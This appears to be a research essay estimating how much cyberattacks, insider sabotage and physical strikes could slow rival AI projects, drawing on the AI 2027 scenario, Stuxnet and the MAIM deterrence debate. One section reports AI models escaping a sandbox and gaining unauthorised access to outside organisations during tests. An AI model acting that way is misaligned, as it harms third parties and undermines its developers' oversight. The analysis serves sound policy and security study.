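| The same conversion, with the effects of sabotage on research speed removed | 7 | 17% |

The last column interpolates between Dean's 10% at a ratio of 4 and his 40% at a ratio of 50, rising by the same amount each time the ratio doubles. Only the first two rows reach the poll's figure of 23, although 15 is within the range of 10 to 50 that Dean took from the poll.

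### What the percentage measures

Dean gives two figures for Chinese sabotage in August 2027, 10% in his worked example and 3% in his table. His written definition, taken literally, is the share of the increase in the multiplier that sabotage prevents, which gives a third figure of 12%. In the example, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 5 in April to 25 in August but would have reached 27.78 without sabotage, so OpenBrain loses 2.78 of a possible gain of 22.78.

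The table's 3% is the most plausible of the three for Chinese sabotage, since Dean writes that China's hacking lags well behind. The choice of definition hardly matters for the main result, because nearly all of DeepCent's multiplier in December comes from growth since August. If American sabotage prevented 40% of the increase, the multiplier would have reached 327 without it, compared with 333 under the simpler definition.

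The multiplier may also be unsuitable for measuring damage, because it only compares research with AI help to research without it. Corrupted data or a faulty computing cluster would slow human researchers too, so both speeds would fall and the multiplier might not change. Dean's percentages make sense only if the comparison is with human researchers whom nobody is sabotaging.

The multiplier also leaves out the progress that comes from adding computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 makes its overall progress only about five times as fast as normal, because half of normal progress comes from more computing power and AI doesn't speed that half up. By the same calculation, the 2% slowdown in December 2026 reduces DeepCent's overall progress by about 1%. A year later, software accounts for nearly all of the progress, so the 40% slowdown reduces overall progress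 by about 40%.

### What sabotage adds to the American lead

Even at its peak, when it slows DeepCent's research by 40%, sabotage accounts for only part of the American advantage in research speed. In December 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1,000 and DeepCent's is 200, so OpenBrain is doing research five times as fast. Without sabotage by either side, the multipliers would be 1,053 and 333, and OpenBrain would still be 3.2 times as fast. The effect is slight in August, when OpenBrain is 2.5 times as fast with sabotage and would be 2.3 times as fast without it. *AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace in August mainly to its shortage of computing power, as it has 10% of the world's supply and OpenBrain has 20%.

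How much time DeepCent loses depends on how one reads the 40% slowdown. Suppose first that it is the total effect of all sabotage up to December. DeepCent is then working at 60% of the speed it would otherwise have had. In December, its research speed is doubling in a little under a month, so it is only about three weeks behind where it would have been.

Alternatively, 40% could be the share of its work that DeepCent is losing at that moment, which is closer to what the poll asked about. The losses then accumulate. If the slowdowns change evenly between Dean's dates, DeepCent loses about 1.4 months of research between December 2026 and December 2027, and OpenBrain loses 0.3. The United States gains a net of about one month over the whole year, mostly after August, and about three quarters of a month in the last three months. The poll asked about gaining an extra month within three. Even under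 the forecast's own assumptions, the Americans fall slightly short of that, because the slowdown reaches 40% only at the end.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain from August to October. In the racing branch, the gap grows to three months in November. On the second reading, sabotage explains about half of that extra month, and the rest would have to come from OpenBrain's other advantages.

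One passage in the scenario seems to rule out a large effect from hacking. In October 2027, OpenBrain and government officials debate whether to stop using an AI that may be working against them. Those who want to keep using it argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project, which *AI 2027* describes as "likely to require kinetic strikes", meaning physical attacks. American hackers would already be slowing DeepCent by about 25% at that point, taking the midpoint of Dean's figures for August and December.

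The passage and the forecast can both be right, because cyberattacks would have to do far more damage to DeepCent to keep OpenBrain ahead during a pause than to widen its lead while it keeps working. If OpenBrain stopped work completely with a two-month lead, DeepCent would catch up in two months. Slowing DeepCent's research by 25% would extend that to 2.7 months, and slowing it by 40% would extend it to 3.3 months.

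## How a cyberattack would slow AI research, and how the target can respond

Neither the poll question about months nor Dean's percentage forecast includes a detailed explanation of how a break-in at an AI company leads to lost research. This can happen in four main ways. An intruder can interrupt the company's computing, corrupt its data or results without anyone noticing, or leave it unable to trust its own models. The fourth is the company's response, which causes further delay because tighter security slows ordinary work.

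| Route | What the company loses | How soon it notices | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted computing | Computing time | Within minutes or hours | Saved copies of the model, spare machines |
| Corrupted data or results | Computing time, researchers' time, valid results | After hours, weeks or months | Repeating important experiments, going back to older code |
| Loss of trust in its own models | Researchers' time, the use of its best models | When it discovers the intrusion | Protected older copies, reliable records of every change |
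| New security measures | A little of everyone's time, every day | At once, though the cost is hard to measure | Automatic checks, dropping rules that don't help |

Interruptions are the best documented of these losses, and they set large AI companies back surprisingly little. Hidden corruption can last much longer than an interruption. The longest well-documented stoppages were ones that companies imposed on themselves.

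### Adding up the lost time

A simple way to count the damage from an attack is

time lost = undetected time wasted + time to diagnose and repair + lasting drag from new security.

Each part should count only the share of research the attack affects. If a hidden fault spoils a tenth of a company's work for ten weeks, the company has wasted the equivalent of one week's work.

In an example with invented numbers, an intruder spoils a fifth of a company's research for six weeks before anyone notices. The company then stops half of its research for two weeks while it looks for the cause and throws out the bad results. After that, new security rules slow all of its work by 5%.

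| Part of the loss (invented numbers) | Over three months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected waste: 20% of 6 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Diagnosis and repair: 50% of 2 weeks | 1.0 week | 1.0 week |
| Drag from new security: 5% of the remaining 5 or 44 weeks | 0.25 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| Total | 2.45 weeks | 4.4 weeks |

Over three months the company loses about two and a half weeks. That is a slowdown of 19%, a little over half of what the poll question required. Even so, the company loses about a month over a full year, half of it because of its own security rules.

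Faster detection reduces the loss only modestly. If the company in the example notices the problem after two weeks instead of six, its loss over three months falls only from 2.45 weeks to 1.85, because it still has to investigate and it works under the new rules for longer.

The sum also assumes that all research matters equally to the company's progress. An AI company runs many experiments at once, and a spoiled one may not delay the next model. But if everyone is waiting for a single large training run, a week lost on that run can delay the whole company by a week.

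### Interrupted computing

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in step, so one failed chip can stop them all. The company then loses the work done since it last saved a copy of the model, plus the time it needs to restart.

Large training runs are often interrupted even without a cyberattack. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions, only 47 of them planned, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. That is an average of one every 2.8 hours. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the time, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest.

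Even if interruptions caused all of the lost time, each one wasted less than 17 minutes on average. An attacker who could only cause crashes like these would need at least 25 extra ones a day to cut Meta's useful training time by a third, and the engineers would be unlikely to attribute that many to chance.

Companies have also become better at coping with faults. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, suffered over 40 interruptions in one two-week period on 992 chips, more than five times the Llama 3 rate per chip. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that up to 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 chips was useful training time, so the Chinese company lost less than three days. When a fault produces a clear error message, ByteDance typically detects it in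 about a minute and finds the faulty machine within 2 to 15 minutes. Its system can save the model's state after every training step with less than 1% overhead, so a crash destroys very little work.

Problems that slow the machines down can delay training more than problems that stop them. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that competing background programs and network trouble can slow training by about 35% on average. That is close to the 33% in Dean's reading of the poll, but an attacker would have to cause the same trouble across most of a company's research and sustain it for three months.

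These figures probably understate what an intruder could do, because accidental faults are random, while an intruder could choose the worst moment to strike and destroy the backups first. A case in Beijing shows how much damage one person with powerful access can do. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer set off a deletion that wiped 89 terabytes belonging to his company's AI games department, including years of training material and the department's own models. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours. Training stopped, and the department's research halted while the company tried to recover the data.

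Prosecutors concluded that the engineer wanted to free up space to secretly run an outside contact's model on company machines. The court ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), which suggests that the financial loss was modest even though the research stopped completely. The obvious protection against this kind of damage is to keep separate backups that the intruder's account can't reach. Backups would help less against an attack that physically wrecked the equipment, as the Stuxnet malware did to centrifuges in Iran.

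### Corrupted data and results

If training continues but produces wrong results, the damage grows until someone notices. The company wastes computing time, and its researchers waste their own time interpreting false evidence. They may also abandon a good idea because a corrupted experiment made it look bad. After fixing the fault, they will recover that idea only if someone knows which experiments to repeat.

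Ordinary hardware faults again give some sense of the difficulty. Chips occasionally produce wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six interruptions during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google expected one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

Wan and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines. The fault appeared unpredictably, so they couldn't easily reproduce it. Large training runs also combine calculations from all their machines at each step, which spreads an error from one machine to the rest and hides where it began. A meaningless value in the results might come from bad data, a programming mistake or a defective chip.

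An attacker could take advantage of this confusion. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by an American army reserve officer, argues that an attack on an AI system may look like an ordinary engineering fault. That would give the attacker more time, but the company can sometimes repair the damage without realising it was attacked. ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one, and it can go back to an earlier version of the code. Both measures could work just as well against a deliberate fault, as long as the fault is in those machines or in recent code.

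An attacker also faces a trade-off between how much damage an attack does and how long it stays hidden. Spoiling half of a company's experiments would do great harm, but only for a few days, until the researchers compared results. A subtle fault in one experiment out of fifty might go unnoticed for months, but it would remove only 2% of the company's work. To reach the poll's 33%, the attacker would need either damage that is both widespread and hard to recognise, or a steady supply of new faults.

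At least one company says that someone deliberately interfered with its AI research. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. Social media posts claimed that the incident involved 8,000 chips and caused $10 million in damage. According to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024), ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that he denied it.

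The two sides still disagree about how long the interference lasted. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (October 2026) describes a technical report in which former colleagues allege that it began in March 2024 and continued until they caught him on 30 July. He now says that he shut down a colleague's training jobs about five times over ten days, and he denies corrupting any systems. The report gives only the colleagues' side. When Huxiu published its article, he had not publicly answered the report, and an appeal in the lawsuit was undecided.

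| Who says so | How long the interference lasted |
|---|---|
| The former intern | 10 days |
| ByteDance's lawsuit | Some part of June and July 2024 |
| Former colleagues | Nearly five months |

If his colleagues are right, a junior employee at ByteDance disrupted experiments for months, even though the company has excellent tools for finding faults. But he had legitimate access, which a foreign hacker would first have to gain. The first project his colleagues say he damaged used fewer than 100 chips, and ByteDance says its main models weren't affected. The case makes it believable that sabotage could go undetected for a long time, but it isn't evidence that a saboteur could cut a large company's research by a third.

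### When a company can't trust its own models

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. If an intruder has had access to such a model, the company may be unable to trust the model or the work it has done. It can return to an older copy and lose the progress made since, or keep the new one and have researchers spend time checking its work by hand. It faces this choice even if the intruder changed nothing, because that is hard to prove.

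The closest recent evidence comes from two companies that lost control of their own AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

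Neither case was an attack by a rival, but both companies stopped some of their own work. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

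A complete stop of two weeks would slow research by 15% over three months. The actual loss was smaller because other research continued, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. These pauses still lasted weeks, whereas most of the hardware faults at Meta and ByteDance delayed work by minutes. The companies paused because they no longer trusted their safeguards, even though their machines still worked.

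A saboteur might therefore achieve more by making a rival doubt its systems than by crashing them, but the rival might not stop. OpenAI and Anthropic had harmed outsiders, and Cohen and colleagues discuss whether companies in that position could be liable under American computer-crime law. A government project under attack would face less of that pressure, and it might carry on with a model it didn't fully trust if it believed it was weeks from losing a race.

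The first repair may also fail. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that OpenAI had caught its models breaking out twice before, when they reached only its own systems, and believed it had fixed the problem. A company in that position has to diagnose and repair the problem more than once, and it has more reason to doubt that the next repair worked.

### Patching and defensive AI

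The most direct response to an attack is to repair the flaw that let the intruder in. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of security specialists, explains that sophisticated attacks often depend on flaws the defenders don't know about. Such flaws are hard and expensive to find. Once defenders detect an attack, they can fix the flaw and warn others, and the attacker has to find another way in.

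This helps explain why the specialists in the 2025 poll might have thought an attacker would need such a large hacking lead. Three months of sabotage would probably require many break-ins, each using up a valuable flaw. An attacker whose AI finds new flaws faster than the rival's AI can repair them would not run out.

Patching takes little of the defender's computing time. *TrainMover* lists urgent security patches among the reasons companies interrupt training. Meta stopped its Llama 3 run at least once a day for routine maintenance such as software upgrades, and still lost less than 10% of its training time in total, including those stops. Finding the flaw that needs patching is harder, especially since AI companies write much of their own software. Golden Gate Institute points out that specialised programs tend to have more undiscovered flaws than popular ones, because fewer people check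 them.

AI can do a lot of that checking, since it can search code for flaws and watch a network for strange behaviour at any hour. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the Saxe interview, AI has so far favoured defenders for these reasons. But an AI that repairs a company's systems needs extensive access to them, and a company that has just lost confidence in its models may hesitate to grant that access. If an intruder has corrupted the defensive AI as well, the company is worse off than before.

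### Isolation and restricted access

A more drastic defence is to air-gap the important computers, which means keeping them off the internet and every other outside network. Remote hackers then need an insider, or compromised equipment or files that staff bring in.

Isolation also hinders research. Researchers can't simply download a program or use an outside service, and they may have to travel to a guarded building. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts the frustration of working in air-gapped facilities among the burdens that attackers impose on defenders. Companies let models download software from the internet because real work requires it. Saxe said in ChinaTalk that OpenAI's models escaped partly because they had this access. Training a model without it is safer but gives the model less practice at realistic tasks.

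Dean's forecast either implies that isolation slows DeepCent only a little or leaves that slowdown out. DeepCent is already moving to its isolated site by early 2027, yet sabotage slows it by a total of only 3% in April. If that figure includes the effect of isolation, then isolation slows DeepCent by no more than 3%. If it doesn't, the American threat is slowing DeepCent by more than his table shows. By his definition the effect of isolation should count, because DeepCent would have worked faster without the threat.

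A company can also limit what its own people see and change. Dean expects OpenBrain to cut the number of employees with access to a large part of its latest secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later, and DeepCent to cut its number from 400 to 100. This would leave fewer people for a spy agency to recruit and fewer passwords for a hacker to steal. Much simpler controls would have helped in the Beijing deletion, where the engineer's old password still worked after his department had moved to other servers and given up its right to use the old ones.

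OpenBrain can shut out 95% of those employees because AI does most of the research by then. The same policy would severely hamper a company that still relied on human researchers, because people who can't see each other's work repeat mistakes and are less likely to notice that a colleague's results look wrong. Tight restrictions could therefore make it harder for a saboteur to get in, but it could also take longer to spot one who does.

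### Will defence win in the end?

Dean doesn't explain why he expects the balance to move towards the defender during 2028, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Software has a finite number of flaws, and its owner can search for them before putting it to use. Golden Gate Institute regards this head start as a real advantage for defenders with good tools. The world also spends considerably more on defending computers than on attacking them. With good enough AI, defenders could use these advantages to remove nearly every flaw.

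An AI project at a single guarded site may be well placed to defend itself against cyberattack, since it can choose its own machines and remove any software it doesn't need. Insiders would still be a weak point.

The opposite case appears in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. It accepts that AI has helped defenders so far but gives three reasons why this could change:

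- The most capable AI is becoming expensive to run. A defender may be unable to afford it for every system it owns, while an attacker can concentrate on one.
- AI may learn to carry out whole attacks by itself. Sophisticated operations now take months of planning and thousands of hours of work.
- AI makes mistakes, and an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can tolerate them better than a defender whose own systems have to keep running.

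The argument about cost is weaker for an AI company than for a hospital or a small firm, because an AI company has enormous computing power and a limited number of sites to protect. But every chip it uses for defence is unavailable for research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as DeepCent, so it could force DeepCent to choose between safety and speed.

Automation matters more for the estimates of delay. Preparation that takes months would use up most or all of the three months in the poll question. CNAS sees slow preparation as one reason why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. If AI can prepare an operation in days, the invasion becomes a poor guide to what cyberattacks can achieve.

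Attackers can also be less cautious than defenders, which gives them an advantage while technology is changing quickly. Defenders have to test a repair before they install it everywhere, since a faulty one could stop their own work, whereas attackers can try things and see what happens. Golden Gate Institute therefore expects rapid change to help attackers until the pace slows, which it warns may never happen. This is compatible with Dean's forecast that sabotage will be most effective during very rapid progress in late 2027 and that defence will gain the advantage in 2028. The 2028 date depends on the pace easing, or on defensive AI becoming so good that the pace no longer matters.

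Lohn doubts that the general question has a single answer. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and found that better AI would strengthen some and weaken others. He describes his assessments as preliminary.

The defender's prospects look better in the narrower case of a state trying to keep slowing a well-guarded AI project. The project has money and few sites to protect, and the attacker must succeed again and again. But security precautions also slow research. If they slow it by 5%, the project loses 2.6 weeks a year, even if no attacker ever gets in.

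## Other estimates of how long attacks delay a rival's programme

In the late 2000s the United States and Israel attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with malware now known as Stuxnet. They wanted to delay a programme that they feared would lead to nuclear weapons. The attack is the best-documented case of one state hacking another to slow a major technical project, but published estimates of its effect range from delaying the programme by two years to speeding it up.

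The estimates for AI projects are newer and less precise. Most come from a debate about whether countries could deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck each other's projects, and they tend to cover missile strikes as well as cyberattacks.

### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, recounts how the malware changed their speed until the metal shook out of control and eventually broke apart. Meanwhile, operators in the control room saw normal readings recorded weeks earlier. The plant's managers concluded that human error had caused the damage.

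A saboteur of AI research would also want to cause real damage that seemed to have an innocent explanation. But American and Israeli agencies spent several years planning and simulating the operation before they released the malware.

Aanonsen gives the usual estimate of the damage as over a thousand centrifuges. A main source for that estimate is the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear work. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, puts the damage at nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 machines of that type and says the loss did not cripple Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The Iranian government admitted only to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges.

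A loss of 1,000 machines out of 9,000 is 11%. If all 9,000 had been enriching uranium and Iran had needed a full year to replace the broken ones, the plant would have lost 11% of a year's work, or about six weeks. The January 2025 poll asked about slowing a rival by roughly a third within three months, a slowdown about three times as large.

### Why the estimates of the delay disagree

Early reports treated the attack as a clear success. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War*, relying on a New York Times report of January 2011, said it had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in the Times that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted this.

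Academics who later studied Stuxnet were more sceptical of its effect. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, quoted by the Cato Institute, concluded that at best it caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran.

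Both camps had access to the same inspection data from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can count the centrifuges at a plant and weigh the uranium it produces, but they can't tell from a count why a machine has disappeared, and centrifuges also fail for reasons other than malware. Someone who already believes that Stuxnet worked can attribute nearly all the missing machines to it, while a sceptic can attribute many of them to poor parts or inexperienced staff.

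People also measured the delay against different baselines. According to Firstpost, Barzashka found that the number of operating machines at Natanz had grown steadily since the attack. But a delay is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the attack. If Iran had planned to expand faster, its programme could have grown every month and still fallen behind its plan. To measure that gap, analysts would need to know Iran's plans, which the inspection data don't include.

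The stockpile figures have the same weakness, since they are consistent with both a six-month delay and no delay. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, an increase that averages about 124 kilograms a month. This doesn't prove that sabotage failed, because if Stuxnet had prevented six months of production at that rate, the stockpile would have been only about 740 kilograms larger without it.

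At a loss of 11%, a plant would need more than 13 years to fall 18 months behind, so the officials' estimate must include something besides the broken machines, perhaps an expansion that Iran postponed while its engineers looked for the cause. This is quite plausible, since a company whose experiments keep failing may also stop to investigate before it buys more equipment. But nobody outside the government can check the figure, and the officials had an interest in presenting a secret operation as a success.

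Barzashka's claim that Iran benefited depends on what happened after it discovered the malware. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she argues that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have remained hidden, and may have encouraged Iran to improve its security. Datamation quotes her as writing that Iran increased its nuclear potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". If she is right, an attack can delay a programme in its first year and speed it up later. That would be hard to establish, because Iran might have found the weaknesses anyway. The summary on the publisher's page for *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* says that the evidence makes the claim of a stalled programme "easily refuted", which is stronger than calling the evidence inconclusive.

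She also criticised the timing, arguing that Iran was not on the verge of making a weapon in 2009 or 2010, so a few lost months did little for its opponents. Firstpost quotes her as saying that a cyberattack could have bought valuable time if Iran had already begun to produce weapons-grade material.

Scholars still disagree about how far the lesson extends. Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's theory that an operation that gains in speed, intensity or control usually loses in the other two, so most are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to matter much. Stuxnet fits this theory well, as it was carefully controlled and took years to prepare. Jason Healey replies that hackers can hit many systems at once, that repeated operations add up, and that states have held back because they haven't yet been willing to compete for higher stakes. A race to superintelligence would raise the stakes,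 and might also produce AI that prepares operations faster than people can.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) use Stuxnet as a precedent for what states could do to each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and since every state can foresee this, none has much reason to start one.

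They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. They think the great powers are already in this situation, because of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project.

In their account of deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how many weeks or months a cyberattack would delay a rival, but they do describe how states would escalate. States would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with data or hackers quietly degrade a model as it trains. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks probably won't be necessary, so states would rely mostly on hacking and insiders.

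They give several arguments that sabotage is easy. A single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage harder to notice. Burying a data centre to protect it from missiles would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it. These points all suggest that an attacker could do damage, but most of them don't help estimate how long the damage would last.

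One of their suggestions, attacking the software that deals with faulty chips, could lengthen the delay considerably. Such software kept the interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training short. If it had stopped working and each interruption had set training back about 67 minutes, the run would have lost a third of its useful time even with no extra crashes. An attacker would struggle to keep this up for three months, because engineers would soon notice that their recovery software no longer worked.

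### The objections and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and everyone expects the retaliation to be devastating. AI progresses gradually, so there is no obvious moment for a rival to act, and some of the work may be hidden. They also doubt that sabotage would succeed, because cyberattacks alone may not stop development and companies can move training to another site or rebuild a destroyed data centre.

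The lack of an obvious moment to attack affects how long the delay lasts as well as how credible the threat is. An attacker that waits for clear evidence of danger will start late, when the rival may have better defences and little work left to do. Starting early risks Barzashka's problem, in which the target learns from the attack and has years to apply the lessons.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses delay most directly. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has no reason to play down ways of stopping it, but it concludes that sabotage would only delay a determined rival, not prevent it from finishing. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread across many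 sites with different machines, and operators could switch off the power before it reached them all. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

The essay also reports on two tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides' progress slowed but continued. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes stopped AI development, but says the sample is limited. This is weak evidence about real sabotage, because the people who design and run an exercise decide how much damage an attack does. One of the exercises is based on *AI 2027*, so its results may simply reflect that scenario's assumptions about sabotage.

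In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a country. They argue, in a passage Hendrycks quotes in his reply, that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. This argument holds even if sabotage is completely effective, whereas MIRI's depends on sabotage being only partly effective. One can therefore accept the RAND objection and still think that hackers could delay a rival for years.

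*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the reply to these critics, makes a more modest claim about sabotage. It argues that the threat can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat can make a state avoid the riskiest methods, and it can force a state that races anyway to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM is meant to disrupt a project before it succeeds. They hope it will delay dangerous development "for some years", until governments can agree on something more stable.

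The point about protection is a good one, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would be. Hendrycks and Khoja give a length of time only for an attack on the supply chains for AI hardware, which they say powerful states could block "for months or years". A blockade or an export ban would do that more readily than a hacker. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", which supports the view that a state could get in but is weaker evidence of how long the company would take to recover.

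A country's policy partly determines how vulnerable its AI projects are. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. RAND authors have since argued for nearly the reverse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends restraint and resilience in place of threats. An equally capable attacker would delay a country less if it followed the RAND advice.

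### Delaney's odds of a six-month delay

Oscar Delaney, one of the critics above, later broke the argument into three claims in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker.

| Claim | His credence |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
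| China then attacks, and the attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down and doesn't risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that this dynamic will slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 70% of 60%, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China's attacks cause a delay of six months or more and the United States then gives up the race.

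The chance of a long delay may be higher than even 42%. That figure leaves out cases in which China sabotages American AI for more ordinary reasons, without expecting to lose its place as a great power. It also omits cases in which the threat alone makes the United States slow down, because the second claim requires actual attacks. Delaney says that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down, its best strategy might be not to race.

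These numbers cover many kinds of attack, not hacking alone. His list starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by hired saboteurs, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and tactical nuclear weapons. It ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States and, he suggests, set AI back by years. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods further down the list. He doesn't say how much each method contributes to the 60%, so it could come mostly from a high chance of hacking that causes just over six months of delay, or partly from a small chance of something far worse.

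The 60% also combines the chance that China would attack with the chance that the attacks would work. Most of the doubts Delaney discusses under this claim concern China's willingness to attack, including its fear of escalation. If he put the chance of an attack at 75%, for example, the 60% would imply an 80% chance that an attack causes the full delay. That would be a confident estimate, given that he had earlier co-written an article doubting that sabotage would succeed.

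In Dean's forecast, Chinese hacking delays OpenBrain's research by only about 0.3 months over 2027. Delaney's threshold of six months is 20 times as large. Dean expects China to slow research by at most 5%, and at that rate a six-month delay would take ten years to build up. Even with a slowdown of a third, it would take 18 months. The two figures are compatible only if most of Delaney's six months comes from physical attacks or from a much longer campaign.

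### Destroying the computers

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates the delay from physical attacks on computing power. It simulates when each country would reach superintelligence, and how much later it would do so if some of its computers or the factories that make their chips were destroyed.

The model works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, which is the amount of effective computing power that a country needs to train an AI of a given ability. Effective computing power allows for better methods. If a new method needs half as much calculation for the same result, every computer counts double.
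2. It projects how much computing power the two countries will have. Global growth comes from another of Dean's forecasts, and the way the computers are spread across sites comes from data collected by Epoch AI. China starts with about 14% of the world's total and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, as the United States restricts its access to foreign chips.
3. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to work out how quickly methods improve, which depends partly on how many computers researchers have for their experiments.
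4. It repeats the projection with the damage included and compares the dates.

Destroying a country's largest data centres does little to delay its AI research, even if the attack eliminates 90% of its AI computing power, mainly because computing power grows so quickly. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip factories alone. If new chips are still made and installed on schedule, the country regains its former computing power in about a year.

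| Time since the strike | Computing power with no strike | Computing power after the strike | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

At this growth rate, the country builds as many computers in one year as it had ever owned, so within a year of the attack it has more than it had before. The research that the missing computers would have done is still lost, so the AI project falls somewhat further behind than the last column shows. But the project gets closer to its old schedule every year.

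Striking the chip factories, by contrast, works best early in the race, when most of the computers the victim will need don't exist yet. Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced chips, and without them the victim's computing power nearly stops growing. At its peak, the delay is almost ten times as long as the one from destroying the data centres. Near the end of the race, the victim already has most of the computers it needs, so losing future chips hardly matters.

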